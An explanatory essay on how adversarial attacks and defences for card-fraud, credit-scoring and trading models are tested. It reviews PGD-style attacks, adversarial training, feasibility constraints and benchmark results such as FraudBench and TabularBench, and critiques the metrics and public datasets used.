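# Testing adversarial defences for fraud and trading models under realistic operating conditions

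## How fraud and trading models work in use, and what a defence is tested against

Banks and card issuers use machine learning models to flag payments that look fraudulent, and trading firms use them to forecast prices and place orders. Some people gain when these models are wrong. A thief with a stolen card number wants the payment to look ordinary, and a dishonest trader may want a competitor's model to forecast prices wrongly. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong output. A defence is any change to the model, or to the system around it, that is meant to stop such inputs from working.

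Global losses from card payment fraud reached 33.41 billion US dollars in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models under attack. Fraud is so rare among legitimate payments that no bank can afford to check every payment by hand, so models do most of the screening. Researchers used images to develop most of the methods for attacking and defending models, and those methods only partly suit a bank or an exchange. The steps in a single payment and a single trade show where they fall short.

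### One card payment

Suppose somebody enters a card number in an online shop to pay €180. The request carries a few raw features: the amount, the time, the merchant and its country, and the card brand. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control that may apply to such a request.

The terminal layer queries the card issuer's server to check the PIN (if the card has a chip), the number of attempts, whether the card is active, the balance and the spending limit. The next layer applies transaction-blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand, such as one that refuses internet payments on unsecured websites. These rules use only the information in the payment request. Both layers have to return a result within milliseconds. The €180 payment passes both, and the issuer authorises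 it.

The system then computes engineered features from the card's history, such as the average amount spent, the number of payments that day and the places of earlier purchases. It needs this history because a payment of €180 may be ordinary for one card but unusual for another. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) notes that some systems also summarise the terminal's history. Hand-written scoring rules and a trained model both use the combined list of features. A scoring rule might give 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. The model, which the bank has trained on past payments with known outcomes, estimates the probability of fraud, from 0 to 1.

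In this design the score comes too late to stop the payment, though it can lead to a block on the card before the next one. Other systems score a payment before deciding what to do with it. In *ARMS* (2020), rules use the model's score and the transaction's features to accept the payment, raise an alert or decline it. Several rules may fire at once and give conflicting results, so each has a priority. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) uses a simpler system with two thresholds. It approves a payment that scores below the first, declines one that scores at or above the second, and sends the rest to review. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, a €180 payment that scores 0.55 would go to review. An evaluator has to know which design a bank uses, because the same fall in the score can release a payment in one system and only leave a card unblocked in another.

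Human review of alerts is slow, and capacity is limited. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail-bank process in which the system first alerts the customer, and a fraud specialist takes over if the customer does not respond. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) assumes a small, fixed number of alerts each day. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the wait for a human check ranges from a few minutes to several days, depending on the alert's risk level. If the cardholder denies making the payment, the investigator blocks the card and labels the payment as fraudulent, and the label is added to the next model's training data. Payments that no investigator examined are labelled later, if a customer complains.

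### One trading decision

A trading model starts from the order book, the exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell a share at stated prices. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, built a small trading model that takes a snapshot of the book every hundredth of a second. Each snapshot records the ten best buying prices, the ten best selling prices and the number of shares at each. The model reduces each snapshot to one number, the average of those prices weighted by the number of shares.

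For example, an order book might contain only two entries, an order to buy 100 shares at €10.00 and an order to sell 300 shares at €10.02. The average price, weighted by number of shares, is €10.015. If another trader adds an order to buy 200 shares at €10.00, the average falls to €10.010, even though no shares have been traded.

The model takes in one minute of these averages, 6,000 numbers, and predicts whether the average ten seconds later will be clearly higher, clearly lower or about the same. A strategy turns the prediction into an intention, such as to buy when a signal crosses a set level. Execution logic turns the intention into an order, allowing for transaction costs, delay, the queue of earlier orders at the same price, and regulation. The order joins the book, where every other participant's software can read it and may place or withdraw orders in response. The firm's next snapshot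 therefore contains some of the effects of its last decision.

An attacker has unusually direct access to a trading model's input, because any trader can add an order to the public book. A thief trying to get past a bank's fraud model can only guess at the engineered features the bank computes. US law already forbids one abuse of this access to the book, called spoofing, in which a trader places orders to give a false impression of supply or demand, often intending to cancel them before they are filled.

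### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's knowledge

The standard terms come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Evasion means altering the inputs a trained model scores so that its output is wrong. Poisoning means corrupting the data used to train or retrain a model.

Most tests of fraud defences concern evasion. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why poisoning is hard here: a bank's training data is not usually online, and genuine payments would far outnumber any that a group of fraudsters could add. These reasons seem right for deliberate campaigns, but training data can also be corrupted more slowly, because a fraud that nobody reports enters the next training set labelled "genuine".

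A test also has to specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's structure, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. The threat model combines these assumptions with others about what the attacker wants, what they can change and what resources they have. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way of testing against the worst case.

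The usual white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original record, $x^t$ the record after $t$ steps, $y$ its true label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets further from the truth. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each feature, how fast the loss rises or falls when that feature increases. sgn keeps only the sign of each of these rates, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the test allows, and $\Pi$ moves any record that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. Most tests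 define the region by a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which is the most that any feature may end up differing from its original value.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, used a budget of 0.05 and ten steps of 0.01, with features rescaled to units of standard deviation. The same settings can be applied to a toy model with two features, the amount $a$ and the hours since the card's last payment $h$, both rescaled in the same way. The model computes $z = 3a - 2h - 3.5$ and converts it to a fraud score, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A fraudulent payment with $a = 0.40$ and $h = -1.20$ has $z = 0.10$ and a score of 0.525, just above a threshold of 0.5.

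Because the true label is "fraud", the loss grows when the score falls, so the gradient is negative for the amount and positive for the hours. One step gives $a = 0.39$ and $h = -1.19$, and the score drops to 0.512. After three steps it is 0.488 and the payment passes. After five steps both features have reached the limit of their budget, at 0.35 and −1.15, with a score of 0.463. A sixth step would take them to 0.34 and −1.14, but the projection returns them to 0.35 and −1.15. If the standard deviation of payment amounts is €100, the attack has lowered the payment by €5.

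PGD needs gradients, which the decision-tree models that many banks use don't have. Testers attack these models with black-box methods that try changes to the input and keep the ones that lower the fraud score.

### How the defences work

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples as well as ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a contest between two optimisations:

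$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the allowed change $\delta$ that hurts the model most on a given record. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimise the average of these worst losses. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of records, keeps their true labels, and updates the model on the results. In the toy case, the altered payment at 0.463 would go back into training with the label "fraud". The method takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and Vassilev and colleagues report that it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. It also prepares the model for the attacks used in training and may do little against others.

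Input validation takes place before the model runs. The version that Zeng and colleagues test computes the average and standard deviation of each numerical feature in the training data, then clips any value more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit. If payments average €60 with a standard deviation of €100, the model scores a payment of €2,000 as though it were €360. The PGD example above moved each feature by a twentieth of a standard deviation, well inside the limits, so clipping would not have changed it.

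An ensemble combines several models. Zeng and colleagues average the fraud probabilities from a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and a neural network. If an attack lowers the neural network's probability to 0.46 while the others still give 0.70 and 0.61, the average is 0.59, still above a threshold of 0.5. The benefit depends on the models failing on different inputs. Adversarial examples made for one model often work on another, which testers call transferability. An ensemble adds little protection if its models share a weakness.

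An attack detector is a separate test that estimates whether someone has tampered with an input, regardless of the fraud model's score. If the detector flags an input, the system can refuse it or send it for review. A detector adds its own false alarms to the fraud model's, and an attacker who knows about it will try to evade both the detector and the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a model that resists them.

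Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds random noise to the input many times and takes the model's most common answer, which provably stays the same if the input is altered by a small enough amount. The guarantee covers only changes up to a stated size, and real fraudsters may make larger ones.

### What the scores measure

The table uses a hypothetical set of 100,000 payments, of which 200 (0.2%) are fraudulent, close to the 0.17% rate in one widely used public card dataset. It compares a model that approves every payment with one that raises 450 alerts, 150 of them correct. The last column shows the second model after a hypothetical attack hides 100 of the frauds it previously caught.

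| | Approves everything | Raises 450 alerts | Same model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, of 200 | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 99.80% | 99.65% | 99.55% |
| Recall | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Precision | none (no alerts) | 33% | 14% |

Accuracy is the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly. It ranks the useless model first, and it barely falls when an attack defeats two thirds of the detections. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* makes the same point with ten transactions, two of them fraudulent, where a model that never raises an alert is 80% accurate. Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine payments that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud.

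All of these depend on where the bank sets its threshold. Two other measures cover every threshold at once. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUC is still the usual measure in fraud research, but most of its curve lies at false positive rates too high for any bank to accept. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* estimates that investigators can check about 0.1% of transactions, which makes a false positive rate above 0.001 too high. On that estimate, a team could check 100 of the 450 alerts in the table.

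PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. The handbook computes it as average precision:

$$AP = \sum_{n} (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

The sum runs from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and each term is the precision $P_n$ multiplied by the increase in recall, $R_n$, since the previous threshold. In the handbook's set of ten transactions, the two frauds have the highest and fourth-highest scores. Each fraud raises recall by 0.5, and precision is 1 at the first and 0.5 at the second, so the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The AUC for the same ranking is 0.875. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the fraud rate, which is 0.002 for the payments in the table, and a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without that baseline.

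Choosing between AUC and average precision can change which model ranks higher. On the handbook's simulated payments, a decision tree of unlimited depth had a higher AUC than a tree of depth two (0.788 against 0.763) but a lower average precision (0.309 against 0.496). Robust PR-AUC is average precision measured on attacked inputs. Many attack papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacked records that the model gets wrong. That figure depends on which records the tester chose to attack, and it doesn't count false alarms on genuine customers.

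### The usual recipe and the conditions it leaves out

A typical validation splits a fixed public dataset at random into training and test records, keeping the share of frauds equal in each part. The tester trains a model with and without the defence, lets PGD or a similar attack change any feature by up to $\epsilon$, and compares the two models on a single score. Baviskar also uses a fixed dataset, a random split that preserves the class shares and a white-box attacker, but adds limits on valid feature values and estimates of financial loss. Zeng and colleagues also use fixed datasets with random splits, and include the unrestricted attack among several tests. This procedure takes few resources and other researchers can repeat it exactly, which matters because banks seldom publish data.

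Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks against models that work on tables of data. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks they found, 13 were adapted from attacks on images. Only five of the 53 papers concentrated on finance. A small change to every pixel leaves a picture recognisable, so limiting the size of the change keeps an image attack meaningful. But in a bank's table, changing one field from "employed" to "unemployed" is a minimal edit that describes a different borrower.

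Many rows altered by an attack are no longer valid records. A loan's instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term, so an attack that changes these four values independently produces a loan that could not exist. Bank software can reject such a record before any model scores it. An attack is feasible only if the altered record is still valid, and some newer attacks include the rules for valid records in their search for alterations.

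Real attackers also control less than the recipe allows. A thief can choose the amount of a payment but cannot edit a credit-bureau file. Testers record these limits in a mutability mask, a list of the features an attacker can and cannot change. The toy attack above freely altered the hours since the last payment, but a thief could alter that only by waiting, which would change other engineered features too. Lunghi and colleagues (2025) add that a fraudster cannot practise, because each attempt is a real transaction on one of a limited number of cards, and the bank may block the card.

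The recipe is too strict in another respect. Limiting the size of the change makes sense if a person might notice it, but people check very few card payments for fraud. A thief can ask for €30 instead of €900, a change far larger than a budget of 0.05 allows. A defence that does well under the recipe may therefore do worse in use.

A random split also discards the time order of payments and can put payments from the same week, even from the same card, into both training and test data. A live model trains on the labels that have arrived so far, then scores the next month's payments, after fraudsters and customers have changed their habits.

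The recipe sets no limit on computing time, but live systems have to answer quickly, and three models and a detector take longer to run than one model. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) notes that EU rules require euro-area payment providers to complete instant transfers within ten seconds, which has to cover fraud checks as well as the rest of the processing.

The last omission is how a model's scores lead to financial losses. Suppose a missed fraud costs €100 and a false alarm €5. The model in the table that approves everything then costs €20,000, the one with 450 alerts €6,500, and the same model under attack €16,500. These totals depend on the threshold, the number of investigators and the size of each payment, none of which appears in a robust PR-AUC. In trading, the link between scores and losses is even less direct. A wrong forecast costs a firm nothing unless it crosses the strategy's threshold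 and the resulting order trades. The price of that trade depends partly on how other traders react.

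## Laboratory tests on fixed public datasets

In December 2025 Baviskar published a test that follows the usual procedure closely. Baviskar trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. A PGD attack with a budget of 0.05 lowered its AUC from 0.735 to 0.6575. A second network of the same design, trained on attacked records, had an AUC of 0.743 without an attack and 0.666 with one.

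Baviskar's conclusion that adversarial training recovered much of the performance lost to the attack has little support in the AUCs. The attack lowered the undefended model's AUC by 0.078 and the defended model's by 0.077. The defended model was better by about 0.008 with or without the attack, and any small improvement to the model could have had the same effect. The defence had a larger effect on calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual default rates. Under attack, the average mismatch was 0.081 for the undefended model and about 0.03 for the defended one. Better calibration would help a lender that sets interest rates from the probabilities, but the defended model is hardly better at distinguishing defaulters from reliable borrowers.

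The attack also makes reliable borrowers look riskier, which no borrower would try to do. PGD raises the model's loss on every record, so it makes defaulters look safer as well, and both changes lower the AUC. This complicates another of Baviskar's results, a 5% rise in the loans' expected loss, which is calculated by multiplying each loan's probability of default by the money at stake. The attack cannot change who in the dataset defaulted, so the rise must come from the model's altered probabilities, probably in large part from reliable borrowers who now look risky. The rise is an error in the lender's forecast rather than money lost by approving the wrong applicants.

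The damage depends heavily on the budget. Baviskar reports an AUC of about 0.71 at a budget of 0.01 and about 0.56 at 0.10, which is not far above guessing. The data don't show which budget is realistic for a dishonest applicant. Baviskar limits the valid values of each field separately, which does not rule out loans with impossible combinations of values.

### The same attack under four sets of rules

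Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much such rules matter. They kept the dataset, model, attack and budget the same and changed only the rules the attacker had to follow. They used four public datasets: real card payments from 2013, online payments from the 2019 IEEE-CIS competition, loans from the US lending platform Lending Club, and card payments simulated by a program called Sparkov. To save computing time, they drew a 10% sample of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that sample. The last two columns of the table are based on those proportions.

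| Dataset | All records | Share of frauds or defaults | Test records | Frauds or defaults among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 5,700 | 10 |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | 11,800 | 410 |
| Lending Club | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 26,800 | 5,360 |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 25,900 | 160 |

They trained a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost (a widely used method that sums the predictions of many small decision trees), and their ensemble of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack on the neural network was CAPGD, a refinement of PGD, with a budget of 0.1 and ten steps. They ran everything three times with different random seeds.

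In the unrestricted version, the attack may change any feature, and nobody checks whether the resulting records are valid. In the filtered version, the tester runs the same attack and then discards the invalid records. Zeng and colleagues also build the constraints into the attack, with a repair step that makes the record valid again after every change. The strictest version also applies a mutability mask, which limits the features the attack may change.

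On Lending Club the main constraint is the formula for a loan's monthly instalment:

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\,r\,(1+r)^{t}}{(1+r)^{t}-1}$$

Here $L$ is the amount of the loan, $r$ the monthly interest rate and $t$ the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. Suppose loan amounts have a standard deviation of $9,000, so that a budget of 0.1 lets the attack move the amount by up to $900. An unrestricted attack might lower the amount to $9,100 and raise the instalment to $350. No such loan exists, because the instalment on $9,100 is $302.25. The repair step replaces the $350 with $302.25, and the attack continues from there. The repair comes after the budget check, so the instalment can end up slightly further from its original value than the budget allows.

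The next table gives the results for the undefended neural network. A feasible flip is a valid altered record on which the model's decision changed. The counts are averages over the three runs.

| Rules for the attacker | Lending Club: PR-AUC | Feasible flips | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC | Feasible flips | Sparkov: PR-AUC | Feasible flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
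| Unrestricted | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0.0 | 0.005 | 0.0 |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0.0 | 0.626 | 0.0 |
| Constraints inside the attack | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
| Constraints and mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

If a tester filters out invalid attacks only after the search, the Lending Club model looks almost perfectly safe, with just 3.7 successful attacks left out of some 26,800 records. When the constraints and the mask are applied during the search, an attack with the same budget on the same model succeeds on 2,832.3 records, more than a tenth of the test set. Filtering afterwards removes attacks that break the constraints, but a borrower who knows how instalments work would have no reason to attempt those.

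Although the mask takes options away from the attacker, it raised the count from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, mostly because a larger share of the flips were valid. Without the mask, the attack changed about 2,830 decisions, and 73% of the altered records were valid. With the mask, it changed about as many, and all of the altered records were valid. The mask probably helped by freezing credit-file entries that the attack evidently did not need to change and had been pushing into impossible combinations, such as more open accounts than accounts in total.

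The PR-AUC of 0.105 appears three times in the Lending Club column because it is about as low as the score can go. With a default rate of 20%, random guessing gives 0.20, and the worst possible ranking, with every defaulter below every reliable borrower, gives about 0.11. All three attacks had reversed the ranking, so the PR-AUC could no longer distinguish between them. This supports Zeng and colleagues' recommendation to report the feasible flips next to the PR-AUC.

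Zeng and colleagues count a flip whenever the decision changes in either direction, so the figure of 2,832.3 includes reliable borrowers whom the model now classifies as defaulters. Only a defaulter now classified as reliable costs the lender money through fraud. Zeng and colleagues do not give the two counts separately, so 2,832.3 is an upper limit on the number of bad loans that the attack would get approved.

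The test also assumes that an altered applicant is still a defaulter. That is reasonable if the applicant lies about income, but less so if the applicant asks for a smaller loan, which is easier to repay, so the model may be right to lower its estimate of the risk. "Feasible" also means only that a record passes the testers' rules. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of similar attacks on Lending Club data, lists borrowers' incentives and lenders' own verification among the things its attacks do not fully represent. For example, a lender that asks for payslips would stop some applicants whose altered records count as feasible in a benchmark.

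CAPGD's published design is another reason not to read the jump from 3.7 to 2,832.3 as a discovery about attackers in general. The version in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) penalises invalid records and repairs them at each step, so competent testers already had a tool that applied the constraints. Zeng and colleagues must have run it without the penalty and repair to get an unrestricted baseline. Their comparison therefore measures what a tester loses by leaving the constraints out.

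### Where the unrestricted attack exaggerates

On IEEE-CIS, by contrast, the unrestricted attack lowered the PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.075, close to the 0.035 of random guessing, but none of the altered records was valid. A bank that saw only the drop in PR-AUC might abandon the model. The dataset stores a category such as the card brand in several columns, with a 1 for the brand that applies and a 0 for the others. The attack turned these values into fractions, so that a card became partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

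When Zeng and colleagues repaired the categories during the attack, 93.7 feasible flips appeared. The mask then cut these to 4.3 and brought the PR-AUC back to 0.412, only a little below the score without an attack. In this dataset, the model relies mostly on fields that the mask treats as beyond a payer's control. On Lending Club, the model relies on fields that the applicant fills in, so the mask gave no protection. Whether a simple test is too harsh or too lenient therefore depends on how much the features the model relies on overlap with those an attacker controls, and a tester cannot know this without drawing up the mask.

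The figure of 4.3 could easily be too low. Zeng and colleagues call their IEEE-CIS mask conservative, and they had to guess what a payer can influence because the meaning of many columns is not public. A mask also treats each feature as either freely editable or fixed. As Lunghi and colleagues note, the engineered features that most fraud models use are neither, because a thief changes them with every payment but cannot edit them directly.

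The budget also prevents the attacker in the IEEE-CIS and Sparkov tests from ever switching to another product or another type of shop, whatever the mask allows. With a budget of 0.1, a category column that holds a 1 can fall only to 0.9, and a column that holds a 0 can rise only to 0.1. The repair step then sets the largest column to 1 and the others to 0, which always restores the original category. A thief with a stolen card can make either switch freely. On Sparkov, where the type of shop is one of only eleven raw features, this restriction may explain much of the recovery from 0.005 to 0.440.

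### Choosing a model and a defence

The rules can change the ranking of models as well as their scores, which matters to a bank choosing between them. Zeng and colleagues compared all three kinds of model using Square Attack, a black-box method based on random changes. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC under the unrestricted attack (0.109), followed by the ensemble (0.063) and XGBoost (0.037). Filtering reversed the order, with XGBoost at 0.548, the ensemble at 0.516 and the neural network at 0.432. On Lending Club, the ensemble replaced XGBoost in first place, while XGBoost stayed first on Sparkov and the 2013 card data.

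The filtered scores are close to the scores on ordinary data. With CAPGD on IEEE-CIS, none of the altered records was valid, yet the filtered PR-AUC is 0.433, the same as with no attack. Discarding the invalid records would have left nothing to score, so the software must have put the original records back. With Square Attack, the neural network's filtered score is within 0.003 of its clean score on all three datasets that have constraints. The reversal on IEEE-CIS therefore mostly compares how the models rank under an unrestricted attack with how they rank under hardly any attack. It shows that the models that perform best on ordinary payments can be the most fragile under unrestricted changes. It does not establish which model a bank should prefer against an attacker who produces valid records, because Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with the constraints built in.

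The defences were tested under the strictest constraints, except on the 2013 card data, which has none. The table gives each defence's PR-AUC under attack and, for comparison, the undefended network's score on ordinary records.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
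| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Clipping made results worse on three datasets and made no difference on Lending Club. This is plausible because the attack's changes are too small for clipping to catch. Clipping also makes unusually large payments look less unusual, and they are one of the better signs of fraud. A bank that validates its inputs this way may not be getting the protection it expects.

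The ensemble's scores are harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues do not explain how they attacked it in this comparison. The only attack they list as running with constraints is CAPGD, which needs gradients, and the trees in the ensemble have none. On IEEE-CIS the ensemble's score fell to 0.030, slightly below random guessing, although the neural network inside it still scored 0.412 under what the table presents as the same rules. The ensemble's low scores are therefore weak evidence against ensembles.

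Adversarial training has the best result on every dataset with constraints, but its result on Lending Club is suspiciously good. The defended model scored 0.316 under attack, while the undefended model scored 0.308 with no attack. The corresponding scores on IEEE-CIS were 0.453 and 0.433. Adversarial training may have produced a better model, as it seems to have done in Baviskar's test. Or the attack may have missed alterations that would have worked. A model can learn to give nearly constant outputs close to each training record, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even though a slightly different search would succeed. The defended model's score on ordinary records would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison of defences omits it. Zeng and colleagues also trained the defence on the same attack that they used to test it. An evaluator would want to see the model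 withstand a stronger attack of a different kind before relying on the 0.316.

### How much depends on the strength of the attack

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* shows how a weak attack can make a model look robust. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network that caught 68.3% of the defaulters in their version of the Lending Club data. CPGD, an older attack that also respects the constraints, left that figure unchanged, while their own attack, CAPGD, reduced it to 0.2%. CPGD appeared to have no effect on any of the five networks they tried on this dataset, but CAPGD made four of them miss more than half of the defaulters they had previously caught.

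Both attacks follow the gradient and look for valid records. CPGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule and never repairs invalid records during the search, so it can get stuck among loans that could not exist. CAPGD keeps its step size while it is making progress and halves it when progress stops. It also repairs the record after each step and runs the search twice, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. With these modest changes, a model that appears perfectly robust under CPGD catches almost nobody under CAPGD.

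Attacks that rely on gradients don't work against every model, so Simonetto and colleagues combined CAPGD with MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that needs no gradients. MOEVA generates many altered records, keeps the most successful and uses them to produce more. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then runs the slower MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. For one of the Lending Club networks, the share of defaulters caught fell from 69.5% to 27.1% under CAPGD and to 7.9% under CAA. On network traffic from hijacked computers, CAPGD had no effect on any of the five models, while CAA cut the share caught by one of them from 96.1% to zero. Two more fell to zero when MOEVA ran for 1,000 rounds instead of 100, so a tester with only enough computing power for 100 rounds would have reported those two as partly robust.

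Results on the 2013 card data give a similar reason for caution about tree models. Zeng and colleagues measured a PR-AUC of 0.774 for XGBoost under Square Attack, but 0.002, about what random guessing gives, under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions and not its scores. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because standard HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change that flips a decision and does not stay within a fixed budget. Zeng and colleagues also ran it on only some of the datasets because of the computation it requires. Even so, given the HopSkipJump result, the Square Attack result is not enough to call the model robust.

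Adversarial training on Lending Club looks much less dependable under the CAA attack than it does in FraudBench. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) evaluated more than 200 models on five datasets, of which only Lending Club is financial. The table shows the percentage of defaulters that each of five neural network designs caught.

| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
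|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Two of the networks improved enormously against an attack that combines two kinds of search, so the good result in FraudBench could well be genuine. But the defence did little for VIME, and it ruined STG and TabNet, which caught few defaulters or none even when nobody was attacking them. STG was far safer without the defence. Zeng and colleagues tried adversarial training on one simple design, and these figures suggest that their result is weak evidence about other designs.

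In some ways Simonetto and colleagues chose the better measure. They attack only defaulters whom the model had caught, and they count an invalid record as a failed attack, so every success is a bad loan that the model would now approve. But the table doesn't account for false alarms. A model could raise its percentage by flagging more applicants overall, which may partly explain TabTransformer's rise from 69.5 to 73.9. A lender would also need to check the precision figures in the appendix. The study also left out tree models.

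The two benchmarks agree that constraints are important. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between how well a model resisted unrestricted attacks and how well it resisted attacks that produced valid records. They used different datasets and models from FraudBench and measured the size of a change differently, so their result is good support for FraudBench's main claim.

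### Ten frauds

The 2013 card data contains 492 frauds among 284,807 payments. In each run, Zeng and colleagues test the model on a fifth of a one-tenth sample of this data, which is 5,696 payments. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, about ten of these are fraudulent, so every score they report for real card fraud depends on how the model ranks those ten or so payments.

With only ten frauds, a single one can decide the result. A model that ranks all ten at the top has an average precision of 1, but if one of them falls to thousandth place, the average precision drops to 0.901. That loss of 0.099 is larger than the attack's whole effect on the undefended network, whose average precision fell from 0.683 to 0.598. The attack did not change any decisions in that test. The standard deviation across the three runs was 0.189 without the attack and 0.262 with it, so the data can hardly show whether the attack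 had any effect.

The scores for the defences are also uncertain. On this dataset, the network scored 0.580 with adversarial training and 0.598 with no defence, a difference too small to show that either is better. The ensemble scored 0.794, but even its lead over the undefended network is smaller than the standard deviation of that network's score. Recall is also uncertain when a test set contains few frauds. If a model catches seven frauds out of ten, its recall is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%.

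Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three runs may be too few for such rare frauds. More runs would help only up to a point, since they would reuse the same 492 frauds. It would have been simpler to use a fifth of the full dataset as the test set, which would have contained about 98 frauds. An evaluator can calculate beforehand how many frauds a comparison needs, and a bank with years of records will usually have enough.

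### Defects in the public data

The 2013 card data is probably the best-known dataset in the field. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *creditcard*, released payments that European cardholders had made over two days in September. To protect confidentiality, they left only the time and amount unchanged and replaced the other fields with 28 columns produced by principal component analysis, which turns a set of fields into weighted sums of those fields. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, by the same research team, mentions the two-day span and the obscured features as limitations.

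The obscured features are a serious obstacle to testing defences against deliberate deception. A fraudster cannot alter column V14 directly. A thief who buys from a shop in another country changes one original field, which moves many of the 28 columns at once in proportions that only the data's makers know. An attack that shifts each column independently may therefore correspond to no possible payment, and testers cannot check whether it does. They also cannot write a mutability mask or rules for valid records. Even an attack on the amount alone is doubtful, because some of the other columns may contain averages of past amounts. The data has no card numbers, so testers cannot rebuild a customer's history and see how a new payment would change it. It also covers only two days, which is too short to observe a fraudster adapting, a bank retraining its model, or a customer reporting a theft a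 month later.

For these reasons, Zeng and colleagues use the dataset as a control. It has no rules to break, so filtering should have no effect, and it had none. This is a sensible use of the dataset, but its scores are much weaker evidence that a defence would protect cardholders.

Careless preparation adds errors of its own. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, reviewed about twenty studies that used this dataset and found that many had balanced the classes before separating training data from test data. The usual tool for this, SMOTE, creates artificial frauds on the line between two real ones:

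$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \delta\,(x_k - x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a real fraud, $x_k$ another fraud that resembles it, and $\delta$ a random number between 0 and 1. If a researcher creates these blends before splitting the data, the test set will contain many blends of frauds that the model saw in training. Hayat and Magnier made this mistake on purpose with a very simple neural network and reached a recall of 99.9%, higher than that of many of the elaborate methods in their review.

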